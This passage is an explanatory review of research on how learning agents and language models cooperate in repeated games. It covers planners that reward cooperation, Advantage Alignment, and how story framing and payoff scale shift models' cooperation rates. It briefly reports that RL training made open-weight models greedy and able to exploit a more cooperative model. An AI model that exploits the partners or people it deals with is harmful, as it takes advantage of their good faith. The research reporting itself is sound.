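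The conditional cooperator loses 5 points when it meets another conditional cooperator, presumably because it sometimes misjudges a harmless move and punishes it. It also loses 16 points to a defector, because it starts by cooperating and keeps offering to cooperate again. But it avoids most of the 58 points that an unconditional cooperator loses, and it is the only one of the four that makes cooperating worthwhile for its partner. Permanent retaliation did no better than constant defection, because the agent treated any departure from its own idea of cooperative play as a betrayal.

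Lerer and Peysakhovich then had a new selfish agent learn Coins against a partner with a fixed strategy. It learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to cooperate with the conditional one. An owner who cares only about their own agent's points would therefore prefer the conditional strategy to constant defection. Using it requires a good model of the game, an estimate of the partner's payoffs and a lot of computation during play. Both sides must also agree on what counts as cooperation, which is harder when there are several fair ways to divide the gains.

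Agents can also learn to reciprocate when their reward gives no weight to others' payoffs. *Learning to cooperate against ensembles of diverse opponents* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2023) gives each agent an extra reward based on how much it predicts it could earn against a selfish opponent that responds to its current policy. Tit-for-tat scores well, while always cooperating scores badly because a selfish opponent would respond by always defecting.

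Perera and colleagues had 20 of these agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma together, and halfway through added 10 newcomers that nearly always defected. The newcomers exploited them at first. The original agents then moved towards tit-for-tat and cooperated only among themselves, which gave them roughly two-thirds of the reward for mutual cooperation plus a third of the reward for mutual defection. In the running game that would be about 2.3 points per round. When the newcomers could learn, the group soon got them to cooperate. Against ordinary selfish learners, however, these agents usually opened with a defection and earned slightly more than they would have from mutual cooperation, so they are not especially kind.

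### When the added reward stops

A designer may hope to reward cooperation for a while, then stop and have the agents keep cooperating on their own. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tested this with a planner, a separate program that observes two selfish learners and can adjust each one's score by up to 3 points after every game. The planner predicts how an adjustment will change the learners' next update, and chooses adjustments that raise the pair's total.

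The learners played 4,000 games with the planner and then 4,000 without it, continuing to learn throughout. All three games awarded 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The temptation and sucker's payoffs were 4 and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3.5 and 2 in Chicken, and 2 and 0 in the Stag Hunt. The table shows how likely both learners were to cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

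| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner at any time | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 games with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more without it | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the Stag Hunt, the learners did not reach mutual cooperation on their own, but once the planner had brought them to it, neither had a reason to stop cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either learner could gain by defecting, and both soon did. Results in Chicken fell between these two and varied widely from run to run.

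While the planner was active, the amount it paid out fell towards zero. Baumann and colleagues explain that it first rewarded cooperation, which was rare, and later switched to punishing defection, which had become rare. By the end it hardly ever had to act. Yet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation collapsed without the planner, so low spending on an incentive doesn't show that the learners would cooperate without it.

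The learners reacted because their policies were still updating. A fixed policy can keep cooperating after the reward is removed, as the agents trained by Willis and colleagues did in Commons Harvest. That cooperation is at risk if the agent is trained again.

### Further training on an agent's own payoff

Baumann's experiment is direct evidence that further training can remove cooperation, but each learner could adjust only its probability of cooperating. Language models begin with habits from earlier training that might be harder to remove. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several open-weight models to maximise their own payoffs in three two-player games in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

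One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions called A and B so that the models would not recognise it. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. In the third, each player had private information about how much it valued coins, and the two exchanged messages before proposing a split. The models were initially inclined to cooperate, but in all three games training reduced their average reward to the level that greedy players get. The trained models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model without this training that cooperated more than was in its own interest.

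The models' cooperative habits came from their general training, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when a term that someone designed is removed from a utility function. But it shows that ordinary training on an agent's own payoff can override a language model's cooperative disposition without anyone intending it. For instance, a developer could accidentally make a cooperative model less cooperative by fine-tuning it to win negotiations.

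Piche and colleagues prevented it by changing how the models learn. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Ordinary training strengthens actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Their method, Advantage Alignment, uses

A¹_t + w_t·A²_t, where w_t = βγ·Σ γ^(t−k)·A¹_k

Here A² is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the added term, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The added term has the same form as a weight on the partner's payoff, except that the weight is positive when the game has been going well for the agent and negative when it has been going badly. The models therefore learned to cooperate with partners that treated them well and to punish greedy ones. A selfish model trained against a fixed model of this kind learned to cooperate with it instead of exploiting it.

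Agents trained on their own payoff can still learn to cooperate. Selfish learners became greedy when they trained with each other, but cooperative when they trained with a partner that reciprocated. Advantage Alignment requires access to both players' rewards during training, but the trained model can play without that access.

### Changed wording and stakes for language models

An agent that calculates with a utility function should respond to the payoffs, not to how they are described. Language models receive their incentives as text, so changing the description may affect them as much as changing the payoffs. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, without giving them an explicit goal. Some versions of the games were neutral, while others were about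 honouring a contract with a business partner, protecting users' privacy or making a cleaning product less harmful to the environment. The table gives the average cooperation level for five of the models.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

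Every model cooperated more in the moral versions, though none did so consistently. All of them cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early. Cooperation was usually highest in the contract story and lowest in the privacy story.

These shifts may be rational, because the stories add consequences that the payoffs leave out. In the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two companies each get half of the users if both respect privacy. If only one does, it gets a quarter and its rival gets three-quarters. When its rival respects privacy, a company that does the same gives up a quarter of the users to the rival, so it would be indifferent even if it valued the rival's payoff as much as its own. Concern for the users would make it prefer to respect privacy, but the neutral version has no users. When Backmann and colleagues only paraphrased the instructions, cooperation changed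 by an average of 1.8 percentage points. They tested this with two models in two versions of the games, so it is limited evidence that the models were responding to the meaning of the stories and not to particular words.

How often older models cooperated depended strongly on the relationship between the players. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compared games described as a business meeting with the same games described as a conversation between friends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4's cooperation rate rose from 0% in the business version to 99% in the friends version, LLaMa-2's from 3% to 91%, and GPT-3.5's from 9% to 32%.

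Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed these rates from charts that Lorè and Heydari had published, so the figures are approximate and add no new observations. In their reconstruction, cooperation averaged 44 points higher among friends across four games and the three models, and 31 points higher after they shrank the effect by 30% to allow for doubt. Errors of a few points in reading the charts could not explain a gap that large. However, describing the players as friends may have implied that they care about each other's payoffs, in which case the models were responding to a different game.

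Changing only the size of the payoffs avoids this ambiguity. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five recent commercial models played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by ten different numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the language of the instructions and told each player that it was either selfish or cooperative.

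An agent with any fixed weight on its partner's payoff would play the same way at every scale, but the models' cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language. A fixed bonus for cooperating could explain a model that cooperates less as the stakes rise, but not one that cooperates more. Strangely, at the smallest stakes, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish than when told that they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when told that they were cooperative.

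Some of the differences between languages may come from the instructions, because the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but asked the players to maximise a reward. That mismatch can't explain the effect of scale within a single language. Han and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperation rate is not a fixed trait. A rate measured with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is therefore a poor guide to what the same model will do when the payoffs are thousands of dollars.

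### Matching the design to the expected change

The next table covers agents that do calculate with their utility functions. For each change in payoffs, it shows what two agents of the same design do in the running game and what one of them gets per round against a partner that always defects.

| Design | All payoffs triple | T rises to 5.8 | Partner always defects (original payoffs) |
|---|---|---|---|
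| Weight w = 0.7 | both cooperate | one may exploit the other | 0 |
| Weight w = 1 | both cooperate | both cooperate | 0 |
| Bonus of 2.1 | both defect | one may exploit the other | 0 |
| Guilt g = 0.5, no envy | both cooperate if 67% sure of each other | both cooperate if 91% sure of each other | 1, once it expects defection |
| DRIVE | both cooperate | both cooperate | 1, once it has learned to defect, if the partner never reports |
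| Selfish, with permanent retaliation and an 80% chance of another round | both can cooperate | both can cooperate | 0 in the first round, then 1 |

A designer who controls every agent and expects the payoffs to change should prefer a weight of 1 to one just above today's threshold. If selfish strangers may join, guilt or retaliation is safer, though some cooperation will be lost to mistrust and false alarms. Guilt and retaliation withstand different changes. Guilt still works in the last round of a game, when retaliation is no longer a threat, but it disappears if someone retrains the agent on its own points alone. Retaliation can survive that retraining because it needs no added term in the utility function, provided that the agent trains with partners that also retaliate.
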